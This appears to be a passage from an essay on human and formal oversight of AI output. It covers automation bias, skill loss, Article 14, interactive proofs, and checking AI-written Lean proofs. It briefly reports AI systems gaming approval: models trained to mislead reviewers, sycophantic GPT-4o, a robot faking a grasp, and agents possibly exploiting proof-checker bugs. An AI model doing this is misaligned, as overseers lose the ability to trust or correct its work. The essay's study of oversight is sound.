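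In a 2010 review of later experiments on automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions don't prevent it. Incentives may do more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of the bias. But the effect depends on what people are accountable for. The engineers whom He and colleagues studied had a target for the number of changes they merged, which gives a reviewer little reason to slow down.

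*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several recent trials, including one by Shen and Tamkin with 52 participants. In that trial, developers who had AI help while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the lowest scores came from those who delegated the work to the AI.

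In a trial with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance while they had it but harmed their unassisted performance afterwards, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, found instead that access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these differences may arise because better learners ask better questions.

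These trials measured whether people learned something new. Bainbridge worried about people who have a skill and stop using it. Only a study lasting years could show whether experienced engineers get worse at finding bugs after approving AI-written code all day. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) considers what may happen to people who never acquire the skill. A mathematics student who has never worked through a certain kind of derivation may be unable to spot an error in one. If so, future engineers could fail to become good reviewers even if today's senior engineers remain good at it.

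### Training that selects for missed errors

Training a model on human approval also changes the mix of errors that reviewers face, which can lower their detection rate. Suppose a model produces 100 answers, of which 80 are right, 10 contain an obvious mistake and 10 contain a subtle one. Reviewers accept all the right answers and catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 30% of the subtle ones, so they catch 12 of the 20 faulty answers, or 60%. They accept the other 88 answers, of which 80 are right, 1 has an obvious mistake and 7 have a subtle one. The developer then trains the model to produce answers like the accepted ones. If the new model makes mistakes in those proportions, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, will catch only 3 of every 8 faulty answers, or 37.5%.

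The model in this example has also improved, with faulty answers falling from 20% to 9%. This kind of selection is compatible with progress and may even be a normal part of it, but the remaining faults are the ones people are bad at finding. Developers can get the same effect without any training if they keep sending an agent's work back until it looks right.

Wen and colleagues reported that training made a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In their programming experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run tests. Since the students mostly relied on a few simple tests, the researchers trained the model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. After the training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose, and the students' error rate increased from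 31% to 46%. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and experiments behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The percentages from Wen and colleagues, including those for questions about long passages, are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does.

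Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that argument doesn't depend on the disputed experiments. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object and the flattering version of GPT-4o both came from training that rewarded approval. But people noticed both problems, and nobody has a good estimate of how much training on approval lowers detection rates for current models.

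### When the reviewer is wrong

Reviewers also reject work that is correct, which the detection rate ignores. Let e be the share of outputs that are faulty, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Assume for simplicity that rejecting a faulty output fixes it and that rejecting a correct one spoils it. After review, the share of faulty outputs is

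e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f,

which is lower than e only if

e > f / (f + d).

With the standard display in the third Magentic-UI study, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers and rejected 2 of 24 correct ones. At those rates, review helps only if the system is wrong more than 13% of the time. If it is wrong 5% of the time, review raises the error rate to about 10%. The rate of wrong rejections rests on just two judgements, and in practice a rejection often leads to a second look that saves the correct answer. Still, the calculation shows how a fairly good reviewer can make a very good system worse. In a review of 106 experiments that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

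These limits also apply to experts working in their own field. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems with known answers from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve most of them in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and the ability to run calculations, solved 49 of them at an average cost of about $2.30 each.

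Astra's score had looked lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. When the researchers went back to the specialists, subtle errors turned up in those solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each case, so the original answer key had contained more mistakes than Astra's answers. The one problem Astra failed asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and it involved some wordplay.

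The specialists had worked out the answers for themselves, as the head nurse does when building a roster by hand, and a reviewer who trusted their solutions would have rejected correct work. Their effort was still useful, because comparing their answers with the model's exposed the errors. But if a specialist and the model had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have gone back to check. The grading also covered only final answers, so it could not detect faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

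*TheoPhysEval* also points to a difficulty in measuring how much reviewers catch. An experiment on detection rates needs an answer key that is more reliable than the work under review. Such a key is easy to produce for a simple question, such as the price of an aquarium pass, but in theoretical physics the researchers had to correct theirs with help from the model they were testing.

### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

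Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, policing and medical devices, where mistakes can do serious harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias.

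The EU had planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The evidence supports some of these expectations better than others. There is no reason to doubt that people can stop a system when they have a working control and the authority to use it. To override a wrong output, they must notice that it is wrong, and participants in the Magentic-UI study missed nearly half of the errors even though they were looking for them. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest safeguard if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent the bias.

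Gaube and colleagues recognize that oversight fails easily, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. They propose several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI system's report on one patient, while a developer watches the system's results over many weeks and retrains it if they get worse, without having to spot the error in any single scan.

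This would help only where errors come to light later. A missed brain haemorrhage is usually discovered, but when a hiring system screens out a good applicant, nobody finds out how well that person would have done the job. For general-purpose systems, Relins and Birks argue that open-ended text often has no agreed standard of correctness, and so no error rate to monitor.

Most of the evidence on human reviewers comes from software and web searches, and a radiologist with a specialised tool may well do better than an office worker checking an AI agent. But this needs to be measured for each system and each group of overseers, for example by giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. Article 14 doesn't require such tests, so a provider could comply with it without knowing what share of errors its overseers catch.

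## When is checking a result cheaper than producing it?

The claim about the two agency shifts in the hospital roster was much easier to confirm than to discover. Many mathematical problems are also much easier to check than to solve. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, a person with a pencil might try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The difference grows with larger numbers. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but the standard factoring methods would need far longer than a human lifetime to recover them from the product.

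Sudoku is another example. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour of false starts, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are still in place.

### Certificates and the class NP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, makes this difference precise. By convention, a method is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an efficient method can check and whose length is also within a fixed power of the input's. "Can this ward manage with two agency shifts?" is in NP, because a workable roster with two agency shifts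 is a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer.

Nobody knows whether the reverse is true. This is the P versus NP problem, and most researchers expect that some questions in NP cannot be solved efficiently. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) overstate this in *The Future of Facts* when they call finding a solution "provably harder" than checking one for many problems. If "harder" means that no efficient method exists, nobody has proved it for any question in NP. By convention, even a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, although no computer could run it on any but the smallest inputs.

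The definition of NP requires short certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but the only available proof that it has none may be a record of every failed attempt, which can become astronomically long for larger versions of the puzzle. Some "no" answers do have short certificates. For example, the factorisation of 8,051 into the primes 83 and 97 proves that it has no factor between 2 and 80. The claim that no roster could use fewer than two agency shifts also had a short certificate, because the whole shortage arose on one night. If the shortage had come from rest rules and leave requests interacting over four weeks, there might have been no such simple proof. Whether every "no" answer to a problem in NP has a short certificate is another open problem, and most researchers think the answer is no.

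This asymmetry helps explain why mathematicians could accept some AI results of 2026 almost at once. The Jacobian conjecture had been open since 1939, according to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full:

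f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A patient student can work out that the determinant is −2 everywhere, then substitute the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) and get (−1/4, 0, 0) both times. A map that sends two points to the same place has no inverse, so the conjecture is false. But Liu (2026) notes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts mostly care about the two-variable case, which is still open. If the conjecture is true in that case, showing it will take a proof that covers every map rather than a pair of points, and that proof could be very long.

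In August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, again with Claude's help, announced new Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. The smallest has 668 rows, a size mathematicians had been trying to construct since 2005. There are more than 10^134,000 ways to fill a table of that size, but a computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in about a second. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (2026), which adds further examples, reports an exact check of each matrix by multiplying it by its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped. A checker can do even less work than this multiplication requires.

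### Freivalds' algorithm

To multiply two matrices A and B, a person takes each row of A and each column of B, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose an AI system receives

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

and returns the product C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry is wrong, since 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50. The obvious way to find the mistake is to redo the multiplication. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper way. The checker picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, one for each column. The checker multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree. In this example there are four possible lists:

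| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Two of the four lists expose the error, so one round with a random list misses it half the time. The chance that twenty rounds with independent random lists all miss it is 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

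The same bound holds for matrices of any size and for any error. If C is wrong, AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say d, in column j. With the other numbers in r held fixed, changing the number in position j from 0 to 1 changes the entry of (AB − C)r in the same row as d by exactly d. That entry can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error.

For matrices with n rows and n columns, each round of checking takes a small multiple of n² steps, because it only multiplies matrices by lists of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices takes about n³ steps. With n = 10,000, twenty rounds of checking take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

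Faster ways of multiplying exist, and until recently many researchers expected that the best one would take barely more than n² steps, which would have left the checker almost no advantage on very large matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the true exponent is 9/4, so the number of steps in the best method grows as n^2.25. The release included a version of the exponent result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, had already written out the faster method, which OpenAI released in October. The November paper adds the matching lower bound, a proof that no method has a smaller exponent. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, its main theorem also states that multiplying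 two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted, but the Lean version covers only the exponent and not this figure. So for matrix multiplication, unlike for P versus NP, researchers have a lower bound showing that producing the answer takes more steps than checking it, if the checker accepts a tiny chance of error. The guaranteed advantage grows only as n^(1/4), which is 10 for n = 10,000. The advantage in practice is larger, because the theoretically best method is no use for matrices of ordinary size.

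### Questioning a more powerful prover

In Freivalds' algorithm, the AI system gives an answer and plays no further part in the check. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power asks a prover a series of random questions. The prover may be far more powerful than the checker and may be dishonest. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of every true claim, and any prover must have only a small chance of convincing the checker of a false one.

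The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1990, is the standard example. Suppose a prover claims that the values of f(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) add up to 17. Both sides do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The prover adds up f over y = 0 and y = 1, leaves x as an unknown X, and sends the result, 5X + 6.
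2. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 and gets 6 + 11 = 17, as claimed. The checker then draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 10, and sends it to the prover. At X = 10 the message equals 56, so the prover must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 56.
3. The prover sends f(10, Y), which is 10Y + 23.
4. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 again and gets 23 + 33 = 56. The checker draws another random number, say 7, at which the message equals 93.
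5. The checker works out f(10, 7) independently. It is 20 + 70 + 3 = 93, so the checker accepts the claim.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims a sum of 18. The true message, 5X + 6, would fail the test in step 2, so the prover sends a false one, such as 6X + 6, which passes because 6 + 12 = 18. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at X = 0. When the checker draws 10, the false message gives 66 instead of 56, so the prover now has to defend 66. It can send 20Y + 23, which passes because 23 + 43 = 66. But at Y = 7 this gives 163, which leaves a remainder of 62 when divided by 101, and the checker's own calculation gives 93. The prover escapes only if the checker draws, in at least one of the two rounds, the one number where the true and false lines meet. This happens less than 2% of the time. With a twenty-digit prime in place of 101, the chance is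 negligible.

The prover must send its polynomial before it learns the random number. A prover who knew that the first random number would be 10 could send 90X + 65, which passes the test for a sum of 18 and equals the true value, 56, at X = 10. The prover could then answer every later step honestly and never get caught. Freivalds' algorithm has the same weakness if the AI system can predict the random lists before it returns its answer.

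With only two variables, the checker could more easily have added up the four values itself. With 30 variables there are more than a billion values, but the checker only reads 30 short messages and evaluates f once.

A prover can also use sumcheck to prove the "no" answers that may lack short certificates. A programmer can turn a set of logical conditions into a polynomial by replacing "a and b" with ab and "not a" with 1 − a. The polynomial equals 1 for every combination of choices that meets the conditions and 0 for every other, so its sum over all combinations is the number of solutions. If the prover shows, using a large enough prime, that the sum is 0, there are no solutions. In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that the questions with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes ("reasonable" again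 means a fixed power of the input's length). This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. The questions it covers include every question in NP, whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and others such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games.

The PCP theorem of 1992 (short for "probabilistically checkable proof") removes the need for a conversation between prover and checker. It shows that anyone who has a certificate for a "yes" answer to an NP problem can rewrite it in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and any supposed proof of a false claim fails at least half the time. An ordinary thousand-line proof may have an error in only one line, and a checker who reads ten random lines has a 1% chance of seeing it. The new form spreads the effect of any such error across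 the whole text.

### The price of these guarantees

A checker doesn't have to trust the prover or understand how the prover found the answer. That is an attractive starting point for supervising AI systems, and proposals for AI debate put a human judge in the checker's role. But these theorems apply only to formal claims. A hospital could use them to establish that a roster follows the written rules, but not that the roster is good, because nobody can turn that claim into a polynomial.

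Even mathematicians rarely write fully formal proofs. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article with proofs written strictly this way. Proof assistants now make it practical to write formal proofs, but somebody still has to state the theorem correctly.

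The prover also has to do extra work. To prove a "yes" answer to an NP problem, it needs a certificate and must rewrite it. To prove a "no", it may have to add up every term of an astronomically long sum, which could be impossible even for a system that had guessed the answer correctly. Engineers have used these ideas to build practical systems that can prove a computer ran a given program correctly, but producing the proof usually takes many times as much computing as running the program. Such a proof could show which language model wrote an answer, but not that the answer was true.

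### Which tasks have a cheap check

Osano distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer without reconstructing it, from unbounded ones, which require roughly the competence needed to do the work. For example, a student can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, even without knowing how to solve the equation, but needs knowledge of populations to decide whether one grows exponentially or levels off. Many tasks that people give to AI systems fall between these extremes, because a quick check covers only part of what matters.

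| Task | Quick check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find a counterexample | Substitute it | Whether the conjecture holds in narrower cases |
| Prove a theorem in a formal language | Let a computer check each step | Whether the statement means what people intended |
| Build a roster | Compare it with each written rule | Whether a better roster exists, and any unwritten rules |
| Write a program | Run tests | Inputs that nobody tried |
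| Prove a theorem in ordinary language | None that settles it | Whether every step follows |
| Choose a model of population growth | None that settles it | Whether the model suits the population |

A partial check can still be valuable if the errors it reports are real. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) develops one for programs that AI systems write from a description in words, such as "minimise the cost of agency staff subject to these rules". The checker changes a number in the description, solves the problem again and tests whether the new answer is consistent with that change. For example, adding a qualified nurse to the ward can't raise the minimum number of agency shifts, because the schedule doesn't have to use the extra nurse. If the minimum rises, the program must be wrong, and the checker can tell this without knowing the correct number.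 But a program that demanded one nurse too many on every shift would pass this test. In an experiment with deliberately damaged programs, the full set of such checks caught only 40.4% of those whose final answer happened to be correct.

### How much better AI systems are at checking

If AI systems are much better at checking than at producing, they could do some of the checking where no quick calculation can. Davidson and colleagues found such a gap for simple facts. They trained eight small models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could supply it, but the gap usually closed with more training. Large commercial models showed a similar pattern with real facts. For share prices, which are widely written about, they could often supply the answer as reliably as they could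 recognise it. When the researchers retrained the small models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave only the new answer but still wrongly confirmed the old one as well.

Comparisons between checking and producing can make checking look easier than it is, because a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested models on puzzles that may or may not have a solution. The models were better at saying whether a solution existed than at producing one that passed an exact check. But about 69% of the puzzles had a solution, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right that often.

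Checking a proof written in ordinary language is easier than producing one, but how much easier varies. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models judged proofs of olympiad problems. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76.6% for a small open model to 87.7% for one of the strongest models then available. That range is narrow, given how much better the large models are at solving such problems. Some of the small model's failures occurred because it filled a gap in a proof with its own argument and accepted the result, instead of reporting the gap.

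Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested eleven AI models on both proving and checking, using the same 31 doctoral-level problems. One small model proved 6% of the problems, and the best proved 62%. The small model rejected 32% of the flawed proofs for sound reasons, and the best prover rejected 64%. Across all eleven, models that proved more problems also tended to reject more flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This supports Osano's view that checking a proof takes much of the skill needed to write one. The weaker models did well on correct proofs mainly because they accepted almost everything. Even the best prover often missed reasoning errors of a kind that it seldom made in its own proofs.

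Expert mathematicians were still better checkers than AI models in a similar test. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems and compared the marks of 20 models with those of human experts. The experts agreed with one another more closely than any model agreed with them, although two experts gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time.

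More recent models can still miss errors in proofs. Liu and two colleagues used AI to prove a conjecture in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking, with models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, found no errors in an early draft. A tool called OSVerify then found one, although it was running on an older model. One part of OSVerify goes through a proof piece by piece and proposes possible errors, and another judges whether each is real. Liu helped develop the tool, and one success doesn't show how often it fails. But dividing the work this way makes sense for the same reason that a "yes" in NP can be easier to confirm than a "no". A claim that step 12 is wrong can be easier to check than a claim that the whole proof is correct, because the checker knows where to look.

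Models can also be poor at writing the standard they check against. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that judging an answer by a given standard is usually easier than producing the answer, but that writing the standard is itself a kind of production, in which models leave things out without flagging them. It also cites a study of software testing in which the usual gap was reversed, with models better at writing down what a program should output than at telling which such statements were correct. If a hospital let an AI system write the scheduling rules as well as the rosters, and the system left out the rule about newly qualified nurses working alone at night, the check would not catch rosters that broke it.

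## When a computer checks a proof, what must people still check?

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, however long the proof is. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the people who develop Lean and its main library certified it as correct, although nobody had read it. But somebody still had to read the statement of the theorem in Lean to make sure that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis and not something that merely resembled it.

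### The kernel, the axioms and the statement

Lean is a proof assistant, software for writing and checking formal proofs. A proof of the statement "there is a prime number above 100" might consist of the number 101, a proof that 101 is greater than 100, and a proof that 101 is prime. Lean checks that each piece is what the statement requires. It would reject a proof that used 102 instead, because no permitted sequence of steps ends with "102 is prime".

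People rarely write out every step of a proof. They use programs called tactics, which fill in routine steps such as rearranging an equation, or they ask an AI system for the whole proof. Tactics and AI systems make mistakes, but a small program called the kernel checks every step they produce against fixed rules. If the kernel works properly, it rejects any faulty step, whether a person or a program wrote it.

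Proofs also need axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, uses three. One of them lets a proof pick a member of any collection that isn't empty. Authors can add their own axioms, and an author who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the author used "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

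The kernel can't check whether a statement is the one people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

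People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. The twin prime conjecture is that for every number N there is a p greater than N such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose an AI system writes instead that for every N there is a p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. Choosing p = 0 makes this true, because 0 is never greater than N and so the part after "then" never applies. Lean would accept a very short proof, with no extra axioms, of a statement that looks a lot like the twin prime conjecture.

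According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's own manual, the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that the statement is the intended one. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code that deliberately tricks the user, and recommends its strictest checks for them.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

Assuming a person can read 200 lines of Lean an hour, reading 17 million lines would take 85,000 hours, or more than 42 years of full-time work. Five days after the release, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer too. At the same speed, an expert could read this version in 380 hours, spread over a couple of months, but it was certified before anyone had done so.

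Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, particularly one written by AI:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

The joint certification, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers all four.

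The match with the informal statement was the easiest part to check, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which takes a complex number s and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Since n starts at 0, −2(n + 1) gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. Excluding 1 does no harm, because the zeta function has no value there. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign one at 1, and the definition leaves that point out.

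Compiling the code takes a powerful computer but little judgement. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow one with 96 cores. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules and no errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, so one Anthropic system was helping to check another's proof, which would be worrying if nobody else had repeated the checks.

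The third question matters because the code could, somewhere in its 17 million lines, redefine a term so that a theorem labelled "Riemann hypothesis" is about something easier. This could be deliberate or accidental, and a reader of the final theorem would not see it. To rule this out, members of the community wrote the statement in a separate file, with no proof and nothing from Alpöge's code. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. One of them, Comparator, also checks that the proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, according to its description on Reservoir, an index of Lean software. The proof used only Mathlib's three usual axioms.

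The fourth question became pressing in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs and found several in Lean's kernel and in other programs that check Lean proofs. People began to worry that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked to, but he still used Claude to build con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

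That proof assumes that ordinary set theory contains no contradiction, and it relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it. It also doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that this is why Breitner also made con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug.

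The current version of con-leche accepted the proof's 1,468,418 declarations (its definitions, lemmas and theorems) in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, on 64 processor threads. An independent checker called nanoda took 28 minutes. The official kernel and con-ron had accepted the proof by the next day. All four checkers used an exported file that contained the proof but no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's library could interfere.

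### Ten proofs and 218 definitions

Few theorems already have a vetted statement in Mathlib. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people and a model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each proof.

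Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the Lean files and found 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. OpenAI had put the statements in separate files, so anyone checking them could ignore more than 99% of the code. But those files introduced 218 definitions of their own, even for notions that mathematicians have long agreed on, and a reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning. OpenAI's records listed the files as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system had looked them over. Kallel and El Louadi grant that a person may also have read them without recording it.

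One of the 218 definitions, for example, is of Kazhdan's property (T), a condition on groups that concerns all the ways a group can act on certain spaces. Lean sorts its objects into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes, and OpenAI's definition considers only spaces on the same level as the group. A definition that ignores some of the spaces could count too many groups as having the property. The restriction is almost certainly harmless here, because for a countable group it is enough to test spaces small enough to fit on the lowest level. But a reader needs to know both Lean and this branch of mathematics to notice the possible problem.

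The length of a proof is no guide to how much people must read to check its statement:

| Theorem | Lean code | Reading needed to check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | A short definition that experts had already vetted |
| OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture | 37,000 lines | 223 lines, with 22 new definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | More than 250,000 lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
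| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines | Potentially all of it |

The last two examples are Buzzard's. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised with AI. He thinks the best evidence that the formal statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, so a mistake in one entry would probably make the statement false and therefore unprovable.

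Kallel and El Louadi distinguish three layers of verification. A computer checks that the steps follow from one another. People who know both the subject and the formal language check that the statement means what it should (statement fidelity). Over a longer time, the mathematical community works out whether the result matters. The mathematician Timothy Gowers helped assess the importance of one of the ten results, a group that lacks a property called soficity. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he doubts that many experts believed all groups were sofic, so he would call the result a first example of a non-sofic group rather than the refutation of a conjecture.

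People often confuse the first two layers. Of the roughly 290 Lean files in OpenAI's October release, about 38 don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI never claimed that they did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may assume it. Artificial Wasteland is a website whose pages are written by AI models. Its *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind those pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen sentences on the site overstated what the files proved.

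Papers can claim much more than the computer checked, even when the central theorem is sound. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that no space matches a four-dimensional sphere in overall shape but differs from it in finer structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many such spaces, but that claim rests on the written arguments.

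### The order of two phrases

A statement can also be wrong because its quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is", are in the wrong order. "There is one person who supervises every nurse" is a stronger claim than "for every nurse there is a supervisor", which allows forty nurses to have forty different supervisors.

Kallel and El Louadi's clearest example comes from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which a team led by Thomas Hales completed in 2014. Kepler's claim was that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Inside a finite region a packing can do slightly better, so the theorem includes an error term that shrinks as the radius r of the region grows. In 2017 Scharf pointed out a difference between two versions of it:

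- As Hales stated it: for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r, the density is at most π/√18 + c/r.
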